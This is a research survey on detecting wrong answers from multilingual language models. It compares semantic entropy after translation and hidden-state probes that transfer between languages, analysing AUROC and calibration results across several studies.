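After translation, overlap rose in all 13 languages other than English, but correlation fell in five of them. Overlap rose about twice as much in Italian as in Basque, so the pattern is weaker than Karkani and colleagues suggest when they say that translation matters most for low-resource languages.

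The results without translation also came from one model at a time, whereas those with translation combined the passages marked by Llama and Claude. Some of the gain could therefore come from using two models.

Even a clean gain from translation would not show that it helps semantic entropy. Llama and Claude could use their own knowledge to spot a false date or place, and translating the answers into English may have made that knowledge easier to retrieve. An entailment classifier that groups sampled answers only decides whether they match and doesn't check them against facts.

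These experiments make it plausible that English helps a model judge an answer, particularly where the model is weak in the original language. They can't show whether translating ten samples improves AUROC, or whether the wrong splits it repairs outnumber the wrong merges it causes. Testing this would require keeping the samples and correctness labels fixed and changing only the text given to the grouping program. Yeom and colleagues used a similar design, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the language of the checking instruction, but they didn't translate the answers.

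Running a multilingual classifier on both the originals and the translations would also help. If only the English classifier scored the translations, a difference in AUROC could come from either the translation or the change of classifier.

### Cost and translation quality

Translating the sampled answers requires up to ten translations per question but leaves the number of comparisons unchanged. The translator will probably use most of the compute, because it generates its output token by token and can be much larger than the classifiers. Artetxe and colleagues used a translator with 3.3 billion parameters, about ten times as many as their classifiers. The total compute may still be lower than with a large language model as judge, which can need up to 90 calls per question. Translating each distinct answer only once reduces it further, since short answers often repeat.

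Translating each answer several times takes more computation but may reduce the effect of a single bad translation. *Modelling Latent Translations for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2021) combined a classifier's predictions over several sampled translations, which improved results and modestly increased running time. Similarly, a program could group two answers only if most of their translations match.

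The choice of translator matters more here than when translations are used only as training data. Replacing XNLI's official translations with those of a stronger system raised Artetxe and colleagues' translate-test accuracy by 3.1 points, from 76.8% to 79.9%. The same kind of replacement in a multilingual classifier's training data raised its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

For some languages, a general-purpose translation system may not be good enough. *BYOL* (2026) built a dedicated translator for Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, that outperformed Microsoft's Azure service. General language models translated far worse than dedicated systems, even with examples in the prompt. When the new translator first translated exam questions into English, every language model tested recovered much of the accuracy it had lost in Inuktitut. Karkani and colleagues also found that Google Translate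 worked better than having Llama and Claude translate for themselves, with a higher overlap in 12 of 13 languages.

Bad translations can be hard to notice. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes systems that translate Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, into fluent English unrelated to the original. An English classifier would treat such a sentence as a normal answer. The paper studies low similarity between the LaBSE embeddings of the original and the translation as one warning sign. A program could use this to set aside doubtful translations, but LaBSE would have to work well in the original language, and the reason for translating was that tools for that language are weak.

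## Can a probe trained in one language detect errors in another?

A probe trained in one language can sometimes detect errors in another, but the results vary too much to rely on it without checking it in the new language. Few languages have enough labelled answers to train their own probe, so researchers have trained probes in languages such as English or French and tested them in others. On open-ended questions, AUROC has ranged from 0.82, as good as in the training language, to below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

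### How to build a probe

Llama 3.1 8B computes a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for each token at each of its 32 layers, so the first decision is which hidden states to use as the probe's input.

Datta and colleagues used only the final layer. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, trained a separate probe on every layer and kept the one that did best in the training language. Kyriakou and colleagues mixed all the layers and let training set the proportions:

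$$\bar{h} = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell\, h^{(\ell)}, \qquad \alpha_\ell = \frac{e^{w_\ell}}{\sum_k e^{w_k}}$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and $w_\ell$ is a number that training adjusts. The shares $\alpha_\ell$ are positive and add to 1. All the $w_\ell$ start at zero, so every layer begins with the same share.

The choice of token determines when the score becomes available. At the last token of the question, the model hasn't written anything yet, so an application could save compute by withholding an answer before generating it. But if the model samples a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, both get the same score. A score taken at the last token of the answer comes too late to save compute, but it usually ranks answers better. For Qwen3 8B's answers to French questions, Kyriakou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.73 at the end of the question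 and 0.82 at the end of the answer. Datta and colleagues used the first token of the answer.

The classifier can be logistic regression, which has one weight for each number in the hidden state, or a small neural network. The 256-unit network that Datta and colleagues used has about a million weights when the hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A network can learn patterns that logistic regression can't, but it can also memorise its training data, especially when right answers are rare. In one of Singh's tests, where a Mistral model got under 1% of the questions right, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.89 and a small network had 0.70.

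When right answers are rare, some researchers give them more weight in training. Kyriakou and colleagues weighted right answers in proportion to their rarity, so if 20% of the answers are right, each right answer counts four times as much as a wrong one. This tends to inflate confidence. The probe learns as if right and wrong answers were equally common, so an answer with a true 20% chance of being right would get a confidence of about 0.5. The weighting doesn't necessarily worsen the ranking of answers, but the scores would need rescaling before anyone could read them as probabilities.

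### Probes that predict semantic entropy

In 2024, Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes, which learn to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. Training still requires several sampled answers to each question, but the trained probe estimates the entropy from a hidden state, without further samples.

Grouping mistakes cause errors in the probe's training data. If the probe learns to tell high entropy from low with a cut-off of 0.75, the wrong split in the Berlin Wall example changes the target from "low" to "high".

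With enough training questions, a probe can average out the classifier's random mistakes, but it will learn consistent ones. If the classifier always put full dates and bare years in separate groups, the probe would learn to rate questions about dates as uncertain. The mistake would then be harder to find, because the probe gives only a number, with no groups to inspect.

Training on English samples avoids the weak classifier in the target language, but the probe then has to transfer between languages, just like one trained on correctness. Like semantic entropy, it also misses wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample. The experiments below all used correctness labels.

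### From English to German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu

Datta and colleagues trained probes on 80% of the English answers for each task and tested them on 20% of the answers in each other language. They also trained probes on data from all the languages together. The table shows the AUROC of the probes that read the attention component's output, averaged over their four models.

| Task | Training data | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
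|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Test language | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| | English | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| | All languages | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Countries | Test language | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| | English | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| | All languages | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Official languages | Test language | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| | English | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
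| | All languages | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Science, multiple choice | Test language | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.64 | – |
| | English | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 | – |
| | All languages | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 | – |
| Humanities, multiple choice | Test language | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.62 | – |
| | English | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 | – |
| | All languages | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.62 | – |

Transfer mostly failed on the fact tasks. On capitals, Datta and colleagues report AUROC losses of more than 19% in German, 29% in Hindi, 26% in Bengali and 34% in Urdu. They appear to have divided each loss by the lower AUROC, the one after transfer. Divided by the AUROC of the probe trained in the test language, the losses are 16% to 26%. The losses are much larger when measured as a share of performance above chance, of which the English probe lost half in German, 71% in Bengali, 80% in Hindi and 90% in Urdu. On Mistral 7B's Urdu answers,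 the English probe's AUROC was 0.41, so it tended to rank right answers as more doubtful than wrong ones.

On all three fact tasks, the study's two sampling methods, semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, both had higher average AUROCs in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu than the probe trained on English. Someone with no labelled answers in these languages would have done better with either sampling method on those tasks. On the multiple-choice tasks, however, the English probe lost only 2 to 7 points, and in Hindi and Bengali it still beat both sampling methods.

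Labelling mistakes may exaggerate the loss on the fact tasks. A probe trained in Hindi can learn which spellings the string-matching rule rejects, but an English probe's training data doesn't contain those spellings. Random labelling mistakes would also lower the English probe's score, but not by enough to explain the loss. Even if 20% of the answers under each label were mislabelled, a measured AUROC of 0.54 would correspond to a true one of only 0.57.

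Using more of the answer helped a little. When Datta and colleagues averaged hidden states over up to ten answer tokens, the English probe's AUROC on capitals rose by about 3 to 7 points in the four other languages in the three models they tested. The AUROC was still only 0.58 to 0.59 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

Adding data from the other languages restored nearly all of the lost performance, but this is no longer transfer to an unseen language, because the combined training set contained thousands of labelled answers in each test language. The probe was also generally no better than one trained in the test language alone. The experiment doesn't show how few labels would be enough. If 50 or 100 were enough, labelling them would be practical in many more languages.

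### From French to five other languages

Kyriakou and colleagues got much better results with 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama and Qwen families. They used two sets of questions with versions in English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. The first has 5,237 search questions from MKQA, which people translated from English, and excludes types such as yes-or-no questions and those whose answers change over time. The second has 4,215 exam questions from Global-MMLU that make sense without their answer options. They never put translations of the same question in both the training and test data.

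They trained their main probe on French answers only, but also trained probes on each of the other languages. The table shows AUROC on MKQA at the last token of the answer. The last row for each model is for the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which needs no training.

| Model | Score | French | English | Spanish | Polish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Probe, trained on French | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
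| | Probe, trained on English | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| | Probe, trained on test language | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| | Token probabilities | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Probe, trained on French | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| | Probe, trained on English | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| | Probe, trained on test language | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
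| | Token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

With Qwen3, the French probe worked about as well in Spanish and Russian as probes trained in those languages. Its weakest result was in Japanese, where Qwen3's English probe did better, reaching 0.78. With Llama, the French probe did better in Japanese than the English one, reaching 0.77 compared with 0.64. A failure with one model and one training language is therefore weak evidence about other combinations.

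A simpler probe provides further evidence that the Japanese result may not be a fixed limit. It uses the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers, with no further training. When Kyriakou and colleagues built it from French answers, it scored 0.83 on Qwen3's Japanese answers, compared with 0.64 for the trained probe. But it scored only 0.67 on French answers, so it isn't a dependable replacement.

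Token probabilities, which require no labels, ranked answers better than the French probe in three of the four tests, on average over the five other languages. On MKQA, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.81 for Qwen3, compared with 0.74 for the probe, but for Llama the probe was ahead, by 0.76 to 0.74. On the exam questions, token probabilities were ahead for both models, by 0.74 to 0.73 for Qwen3 and 0.79 to 0.75 for Llama. Even probes trained in the test language were only slightly better than Qwen3's token probabilities on MKQA, with an average of 0.82.

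The probe was usually better calibrated than token probabilities. With Qwen3 on MKQA, its ECE was between 0.16 and 0.24 in the five other languages, compared with 0.54 to 0.62 for token probabilities. But a probe that ranked answers well could still be poorly calibrated. Llama's French probe had an AUROC of 0.77 in Spanish, but its ECE rose from 0.11 in French to 0.54 in Spanish, even though Spanish was the language most closely related to French in the test. Most of that error must be overconfidence, because Llama answered only 24% of the Spanish questions correctly. Showing Spanish speakers the French probe's scores as percentages would have misled them badly.

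GPT-4.1 models labeled the answers for correctness. To check these labels, two native speakers of each language independently marked 50 answers. Where the two speakers agreed, the models' labels matched theirs 90% of the time. The models mostly erred by being too strict, rejecting 14% of the right answers in English, 20% to 25% in French, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and 38% in Japanese. The Japanese figure is very rough because it represents about 5 of only 13 right answers.

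This strictness probably lowered the measured AUROCs somewhat, particularly in Japanese. It is less likely to explain why Qwen3's token probabilities did so much better in Japanese than its French probe, because both scores were measured against the same labels. On the exam questions, the probe was also trained on one judge's labels and tested on another's, because GPT-4.1 judged the French answers and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini judged the rest. The two judges agreed on 94% of Llama's French answers, but Kyriakou and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the other languages.

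### Between English and Arabic

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested transfer in both directions between English and Arabic. It used TruthfulQA, a set of English questions that invite common misconceptions, and kept 772 whose meaning survived translation into Arabic. Six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered the questions in each language, and GPT-4o labelled the answers.

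Their detector measures how much the hidden state and the attention pattern change between every second layer, instead of reading the hidden states directly. It averages these changes over the answer and adds summaries of the token probabilities, such as the lowest probability among the chosen top tokens. A small neural network then uses these features to predict whether the answer is wrong. The table shows its AUROC.

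| Model | English to English | Arabic to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA 9B | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

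Alansari and colleagues write that transfer between English and Arabic reduced performance for every model, but the detectors for Phi-4-mini lost almost nothing in either direction. Those for SILMA, which its developers optimised for Arabic, fell below chance in both directions. For Aya, the detector trained on English did nearly as well on Arabic answers as one trained on Arabic, while the detector trained on Arabic lost most of its performance on English answers.

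Each language's test set has only 193 questions. The published F1 scores imply that Phi-4-mini answered about 45 of the Arabic questions correctly, so its AUROC of 0.78 is uncertain by about 0.07 either way. The differences between ALLaM and Phi-4-mini are large enough to be convincing, but many of the smaller differences are not.

In another test, Alansari and colleagues used HalluScore, a set of Arabic questions, to change the questions as well as the language. Detectors trained on English TruthfulQA averaged an AUROC of 0.65 on HalluScore, compared with 0.68 for detectors trained on HalluScore itself. The loss looks smaller than with the translated questions, but the numbers are even less certain. Phi-4-mini got only about 9 of the 206 test questions right, so a few unusual answers could change its AUROC considerably.

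Detectors can do worse on new questions even when the language stays the same. Those trained on HalluScore averaged 0.68 on the Arabic version of TruthfulQA, 7 points below those trained on that version. Switching from English to Arabic with matching questions lowered scores by 12 points. In applications, both changes would usually occur together, because users won't ask translations of the training questions.

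Alansari and colleagues also helped the detector by rescaling its measurements separately in each language, using the test answers but not their labels. A probe for a new language might lack this help, because an application could do the same only after collecting a batch of answers in that language.

### From Hindi or English to Hinglish

Many people in India mix Hindi and English within a sentence, which is called Hinglish. Singh tested whether probes trained on ordinary Hindi or English could detect errors when the question and its supporting passage were in Hinglish. Singh couldn't get suitable natural examples, and instead used a program to convert 2,242 Hindi items into Hinglish. The program kept the Hindi grammar and was set to replace 40% of the content words, such as nouns and verbs, with English words from a bilingual dictionary.

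Three models then answered each question from its passage. An answer counted as right if its word overlap with the reference answer, measured by F1, was at least 0.5. The table shows AUROC for probes that read the last token of the answer, and the share of Hinglish answers that counted as right.

| Model | English to English | English to Hinglish | Hindi to Hinglish | Hinglish answers labelled right |
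|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 | under 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 6% |

Singh concludes that the signal holds up well when languages are mixed. The numbers are the highest of any transfer experiment described so far, but there are several reasons to doubt that they would be as high for real users. Every Hinglish test question is a rewritten Hindi question, and the Hindi probes were trained on all the Hindi originals, which usually had the same answers. A probe could therefore do well by memorizing which passages the model had trouble with.

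The labels also look unreliable. Mistral got 61% of the English questions right but only 17 of the 2,242 Hindi ones, even though the answers were in the passages it had been given. It may often have replied in English or in Latin letters. Such a reply shares no words with a Hindi reference answer, so the rule would mark it wrong even if it was correct. A probe could then reach a high AUROC by recognising the language of the reply rather than detecting errors.

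All of the English probes did better on Hinglish than on English, the language they were trained on. This adds to the suspicion and suggests that the two labels were unusually easy to tell apart in Hinglish. Singh notes that with so few right answers, AUROC is noisy and may be too high, and that natural Hinglish varies more in spelling and in where speakers switch languages. A fairer test would keep related items out of the training data and have a Hindi speaker check the labels.

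### Translated answers that the model did not write

*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) tested a more elaborate detector in French, Bengali and Amharic. Its inputs are summary statistics from many layers of Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, such as the average size and spread of the numbers in each hidden state. A neural network combines these statistics, and several classifiers use its output to make the final prediction.

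The detector's AUROC was as high as 0.99 in English. Alvi and colleagues report that in the other languages, too, it consistently outperformed the methods they compared it with. They say it needs no fine-tuning for each language, but this could refer to either the detector or the language model, which they left unchanged. Singh describes the test as transfer from English to the three other languages.

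Whatever the training languages were, this experiment tests something different from the others, because Llama and Mistral read each question with an answer they hadn't written. Alvi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate English questions and their answers, which were already labelled right or wrong, and copied the labels to the translations. One set, HaluEval, already contained wrong answers. For the other, TriviaQA, they collected wrong answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small model that makes many mistakes, and paired them with the correct ones.

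Suppose a test translated into Amharic pairs the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with the answers "Canberra" and "Sydney". A probe can succeed on this test if the model's hidden states differ when the model reads the true answer and when it reads the false one. If the model has to answer the question itself, it might write Sydney, a misspelled name, a reply in English or something unintelligible. A probe for an Amharic application has to handle all of these outputs, but the translated test contains few of them.

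Fixed answers do have advantages. Every language has the same questions, the same errors and the same share of right answers, so differences in the model's accuracy can't distort the comparison. Nobody has to judge whether an Amharic answer is correct, either, as long as the translation preserves the original meaning. Alvi and colleagues checked 600 translated items, found 96% accurate and corrected the rest. Three of the researchers are native speakers of Bengali, but the team had to check the French and Amharic items by translating them back into English, which can miss unnatural wording.

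The TriviaQA pairs create another risk because the right answers come from the data set and the wrong ones from Gemma, so the two may differ in length or style. If Gemma tends to write longer answers, a detector could learn to treat length as a sign of error, and the difference in length would probably survive translation. The detector would then transfer very well between languages without helping users find their own model's errors.

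### What each study counts as success

The five studies all describe transfer between languages, but they test different things.

| Study | Training and test languages | Answers the probe scores | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | English to German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu | the model's own | weak on facts, much better on multiple choice |
| Kyriakou and colleagues | each of six languages to the other five | the model's own | often close to a probe trained in the test language |
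| Alansari and colleagues | English to Arabic and the reverse | the model's own | depends strongly on the model and direction |
| Singh | Hindi or English to synthetic Hinglish | the model's own, based on a passage | close to a probe trained on Hinglish, but with related questions in training |
| Alvi and colleagues | English to French, Bengali and Amharic, according to Singh | translated answers from other sources | better than the other methods tested |

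Whether an AUROC of 0.75 is good therefore depends on the model and language. For Qwen2.5 in Arabic, it would beat the detector trained on Arabic answers, but for Qwen3 in Japanese, it would be well below both a probe trained on Japanese and the model's own token probabilities. The comparison with token probabilities or sampling matters most to someone who has no labels in the language, because they could use those methods instead.

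Very little of this evidence comes from low-resource languages. These studies tested a transferred probe on a model's own answers in only two, Bengali and Urdu, where it performed close to chance on capitals. Whether these two count as low-resource is debatable, since Alvi and colleagues class Bengali as medium-resource. Alvi and colleagues also tested Amharic, but only with translated answers. None of the five studies tested a probe on a model's own answers in any language of sub-Saharan Africa. Kyriakou and colleagues expect transfer to get worse in languages that are less related to the training language, use a different script or make up less of the model's training text.

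## Why does probe transfer succeed in some experiments and fail in others?

The sharpest contrast is between Datta and colleagues, whose English probes mostly failed on factual questions in other languages, and Kyriakou and colleagues, whose French probes often worked. Their experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference explains their results.

| | Transfer mostly failed on facts | Transfer often worked |
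|---|---|---|
| Layer | final | weighted mix of all layers |
| Token | first of the answer | last of the question or of the answer |
| Probe | network with 256 hidden units | linear |
| Training language | English | mainly French |
| Test languages | German, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu | English, Spanish, Polish, Russian, Japanese |
| Questions | facts about places | web searches and exam questions |
| Labels | string matching | GPT-4.1 models as judges |

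The evidence is stronger for the layer, the token and the alignment between languages, because some experiments changed only one of these. The evidence on distance between languages and differences in accuracy comes only from comparing languages. The type of probe and the labels may also matter, but none of these studies tested how changing either one affects transfer.

### Which layer the probe reads

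Datta and colleagues took their probe's inputs from the final layer because earlier work had found no gain from other layers. The choice of layer could still matter for transfer, even if it makes no difference within one language. The layers nearest the output prepare the next token, so they tend to be more language-specific than the middle layers.

Kyriakou and colleagues tested which layers their probe relied on by disabling three neighbouring layers at a time. In one version, they set the weights of those layers to zero and rescaled the rest. In the other, they randomly swapped the layers' contributions between answers, which kept the contributions at their usual size but removed any information about the answer being scored. The probe got worse when they disabled middle layers, but transfer sometimes improved when they disabled late ones, perhaps because the probe had learned patterns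 there that hold only in its training language.

Disabling the middle layers hurt ranking about as much in French as in the other languages. This shows that the useful signal is in the middle layers, but not that those layers matter more for ranking after transfer. Calibration did suffer more in the other languages than in French.

The learned weights were not essential, since a probe that gave every layer the same weight did about as well. When Kyriakou and colleagues repeated the ablations on this equal-weight probe, the same layers mattered most. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state from the layer before, so information from the middle layers is still present in later layers and in a plain average. The final layer should therefore contain some of this information too, mixed with whatever the last layers add.

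Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared layers more directly in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*. They trained a separate linear probe for every layer and each of eight languages, including English, Thai, Khmer and Lao, then tested each probe on the other seven languages. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, transfer was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layers were nearer the middle. In both models, transfer got worse again in the final layers.

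These probes predicted whether a question rests on a false premise (as in "When did Google release ChatGPT?"), not whether the model's answer was right. The results support the idea that the final layer is a poor choice for transfer, but nobody appears to have repeated Datta and colleagues' experiment with a middle layer.

The final layer can't be the whole explanation, because Datta and colleagues used the same layer and token for multiple-choice questions, where the English probes lost only 2 to 7 points. One possible reason is that a multiple-choice reply usually starts with a letter from A to D in every language, while a factual answer starts with part of a name in the local spelling. If the probe learns which names tend to be right, that knowledge won't help when the names look different. The German results fit this guess. AUROC fell by 0.12 for the capitals in the test, which English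 and German often spell the same way, but by 0.26 for countries and 0.19 for official languages, whose names usually differ.

### Better calibration before the final layer

There is separate evidence that the final layer is a poor place to read confidence in languages other than English. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured confidence without training probes. They applied the model's output step to the hidden state at each layer, as if the model had stopped there, and recorded the resulting probability of the answer the model finally chose.

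The main tests used multiple-choice questions. With Llama 3, final-layer ECE was 0.05 in English and averaged 0.23 in 14 other languages. Calibration in English improved all the way to the final layer, but in most other languages it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32. On a separate test set, choosing layers for each language lowered average ECE from 0.22 to 0.06 and raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73. With Aya, a multilingual model, ECE also improved, but AUROC stayed at 0.68.

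This is weaker evidence about transfer, because Zhou and colleagues used labelled questions in each language to choose the layers. The gains were also smaller in a test of open-ended questions with Llama 3, where average ECE outside English fell from 0.26 to 0.21 and English ECE rose from 0.16 to 0.18. The best layers were later than the middle ones that mattered in Kyriakou and colleagues' experiments, but the methods aren't directly comparable. A model's output step is trained only on the final hidden state and may be unable to use a signal that a probe could detect in an earlier layer.

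### Which token the probe reads

Kyriakou and colleagues trained probes at two tokens and kept everything else the same. The AUROCs below are for the search questions, averaged over the five languages other than French.

| Model | Token | Probe trained on French | Probe trained on test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | end of question | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| | end of answer | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | end of question | 0.67 | 0.66 |
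| | end of answer | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Both kinds of probe ranked answers better at the end of the answer than at the end of the question. But the French probe's disadvantage was no larger at the end of the question, and with Llama it disappeared. Using an early token seems to limit how well any probe can rank answers, without making transfer harder. In Datta and colleagues' experiment, the first answer token did carry a usable signal on the fact tasks, since probes trained in the test language could detect it and only those trained in English couldn't.

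How a probe combines tokens may matter more. When Xiao and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all the question's tokens instead of using only the last one, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 86.1% within a language, but from 84.0% to 79.5% on other languages.

### Distance between languages

Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that ranking is worse when the languages are less similar, and that transfer works best between languages that share a family branch and a script. The table below shows the French probe's AUROC at the end of the answer minus that of a probe trained in the test language.

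| Model and questions | Spanish | English | Polish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, search | −0.01 | −0.08 | −0.09 | +0.01 | −0.23 |
| Llama 3.1, search | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3, exam | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.1, exam | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

On average, Spanish lost the least (0.02) and Japanese the most (0.09), as expected from their distance. But much of the Japanese average comes from one result. Without it, Japanese lost 0.04, about the same as English, Polish and Russian. The pattern holds in these averages but is too weak to predict how a given model will do in a given language.

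The distance between languages explains Datta and colleagues' results even less well. German is closely related to English and uses the same script, yet the English probes lost an average of 0.19 in AUROC on the German fact tasks, the same as in Bengali.

Transfer can also differ by direction, although the distance between two languages is the same both ways. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, an English probe was 89% accurate on English questions but only 79% accurate on Khmer ones, even at the best layer for transfer. Khmer probes lost relatively little accuracy on other languages. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the features available in Khmer also exist in languages with more training text, but that not all of those languages' features are available in Khmer. If so, labelling data in a low-resource language might produce a probe that transfers more widely, though this hasn't been shown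 for probes that distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The effect of how much training text a language has is hard to separate from the effect of its distance from English. Alvi and colleagues' detector scored 98% in English, 96% in French and 89% in Bengali with Mistral 7B on one set of translated answers. The model's accuracy can't explain the decline, because the answers were fixed. But Bengali is further from English than French is and also less common in the training text.

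### Why the middle layers are shared

Kyriakou and colleagues describe two views of why languages have similar representations in a model's middle layers. In the English-centred view, the model converts its input into a form shaped by its main training language, usually English, processes it in that form, and converts the result back. Some studies have found that words pass through English-like representations before the output, or that the middle layers represent words from other scripts in Latin letters.

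On the language-neutral view, the middle layers represent concepts that don't belong to any one language. Researchers have found that language-specific neurons are mostly in the lower and upper layers, and one analysis found no consistently dominant language in the middle layers.

Either view could explain successful transfer. In Kyriakou and colleagues' experiments, French and English probes each lost about 0.05 in AUROC compared with probes trained in the test language, averaged over both models and both question sets. English therefore showed no clear average advantage over French as a training language, although the English-centred view might lead us to expect one. That view could still be right, since the model might convert French into the same English-like form before the probe reads it.

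### When the share of right answers changes

A probe can rank answers as well in a new language as in the one it was trained on and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the hidden states for right answers have the same distribution in both languages, as do those for wrong answers, but the model is right less often in the new language. AUROC stays the same because it doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers, but confidences that were calibrated in the training language will be too high. A hidden state that accompanies a right answer half the time in the training language will do so less often in the new one.

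If $p$ is the original confidence, and $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ are the shares of right answers in the training and test languages, the corrected confidence $p'$ follows from the odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}{\pi_s/(1-\pi_s)}$$

Llama 3.1 answered 27% of the search questions correctly in French (odds of 0.37) and 14% in Japanese (odds of 0.163). A confidence of 0.50 has odds of 1, so correcting it for the lower accuracy in Japanese gives odds of 0.163/0.37, or 0.44. The corrected confidence is 0.44/1.44, or about 0.31.

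This example assumes that every training answer had equal weight. Kyriakou and colleagues gave right answers more weight because they were rare, so $\pi_s$ is effectively 0.5 for their probe, and a confidence of 0.50 becomes 0.14 in Japanese. With or without this weighting, the correction requires an estimate of the model's accuracy in the new language. An estimate of 14% from 100 randomly chosen labelled answers would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 percentage points.

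Kyriakou and colleagues find that calibration depends more on the difference in accuracy than on distance between languages. Their own results for Llama on the search questions fit this poorly:

| | French | Polish | Spanish | English | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 27% | 26% | 24% | 38% | 17% | 14% |
| ECE of the French probe | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |

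Expected calibration error (ECE) was the same in Russian as in French, even though accuracy was much lower in Russian. Spanish had by far the worst ECE, with accuracy close to that of French (24% versus 27%). If accuracy had been the only thing to change, a perfectly calibrated French probe would have had an ECE of at most 0.03 in Spanish.

A constant offset between the two languages' hidden states could explain a much larger error. A linear probe would then add the same amount to every Spanish answer's score before converting it to a confidence between 0 and 1. Adding 2 to the score raises a confidence of 0.27 to 0.73 but doesn't change the order of the answers. Kyriakou and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but others have tried to remove such offsets.

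### Aligning the two languages

Xiao and colleagues tried two ways of making hidden states from a new language look more like those the probe was trained on, without retraining the probe. The simpler one, mean-shifting, adds the difference between the two languages' average hidden states:

$$h' = h + (\mu_s - \mu_t)$$

where $\mu_s$ is the average in the probe's training language and $\mu_t$ the average in the new one. The averages can come from about 480 translated pairs of questions, or from about 7,000 unrelated questions in each language. With English, Thai and Chinese, accuracy at detecting false premises was:

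| Layer | No shift | Shift from translated pairs | Shift from unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.1% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 66.3% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| 17 | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| 18 | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.6% |

Mean-shifting helped greatly in the lower layers but hardly at all at layers 17 and 18, where transfer was already good. With a linear probe, the shift adds the same amount to every score in a language, so it can't change how the questions are ranked, or the AUROC, within that language. At layer 4, the probe must already have ranked the questions fairly well, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. Mean-shifting might therefore fix overconfidence like Llama's in Spanish.

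Linear projection can change the ranking because it also rotates and stretches the hidden states. It finds the matrix $W$ that best converts the new language's hidden states into those of the training language, using translated pairs of questions:

$$\min_W \lVert X_s - X_t W \rVert^2, \qquad h' = hW$$

Matching rows of $X_s$ and $X_t$ are the hidden states for the same question in the two languages. A few hundred pairs were enough to bring accuracy close to that of probes trained in the test language, and in some cases above it. For Qwen2.5 14B, the best result on Khmer questions (88%) came from a Malay probe after projection rather than from a Khmer probe.

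This is the strongest evidence that misalignment between languages causes transfer to fail, because Xiao and colleagues changed the alignment and kept the probe the same. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to translate questions from Lao to English or from Khmer to Thai. Probe accuracy in the upper layers then rose by more than 10 points, even though the translation data didn't include labels for which questions were answerable.

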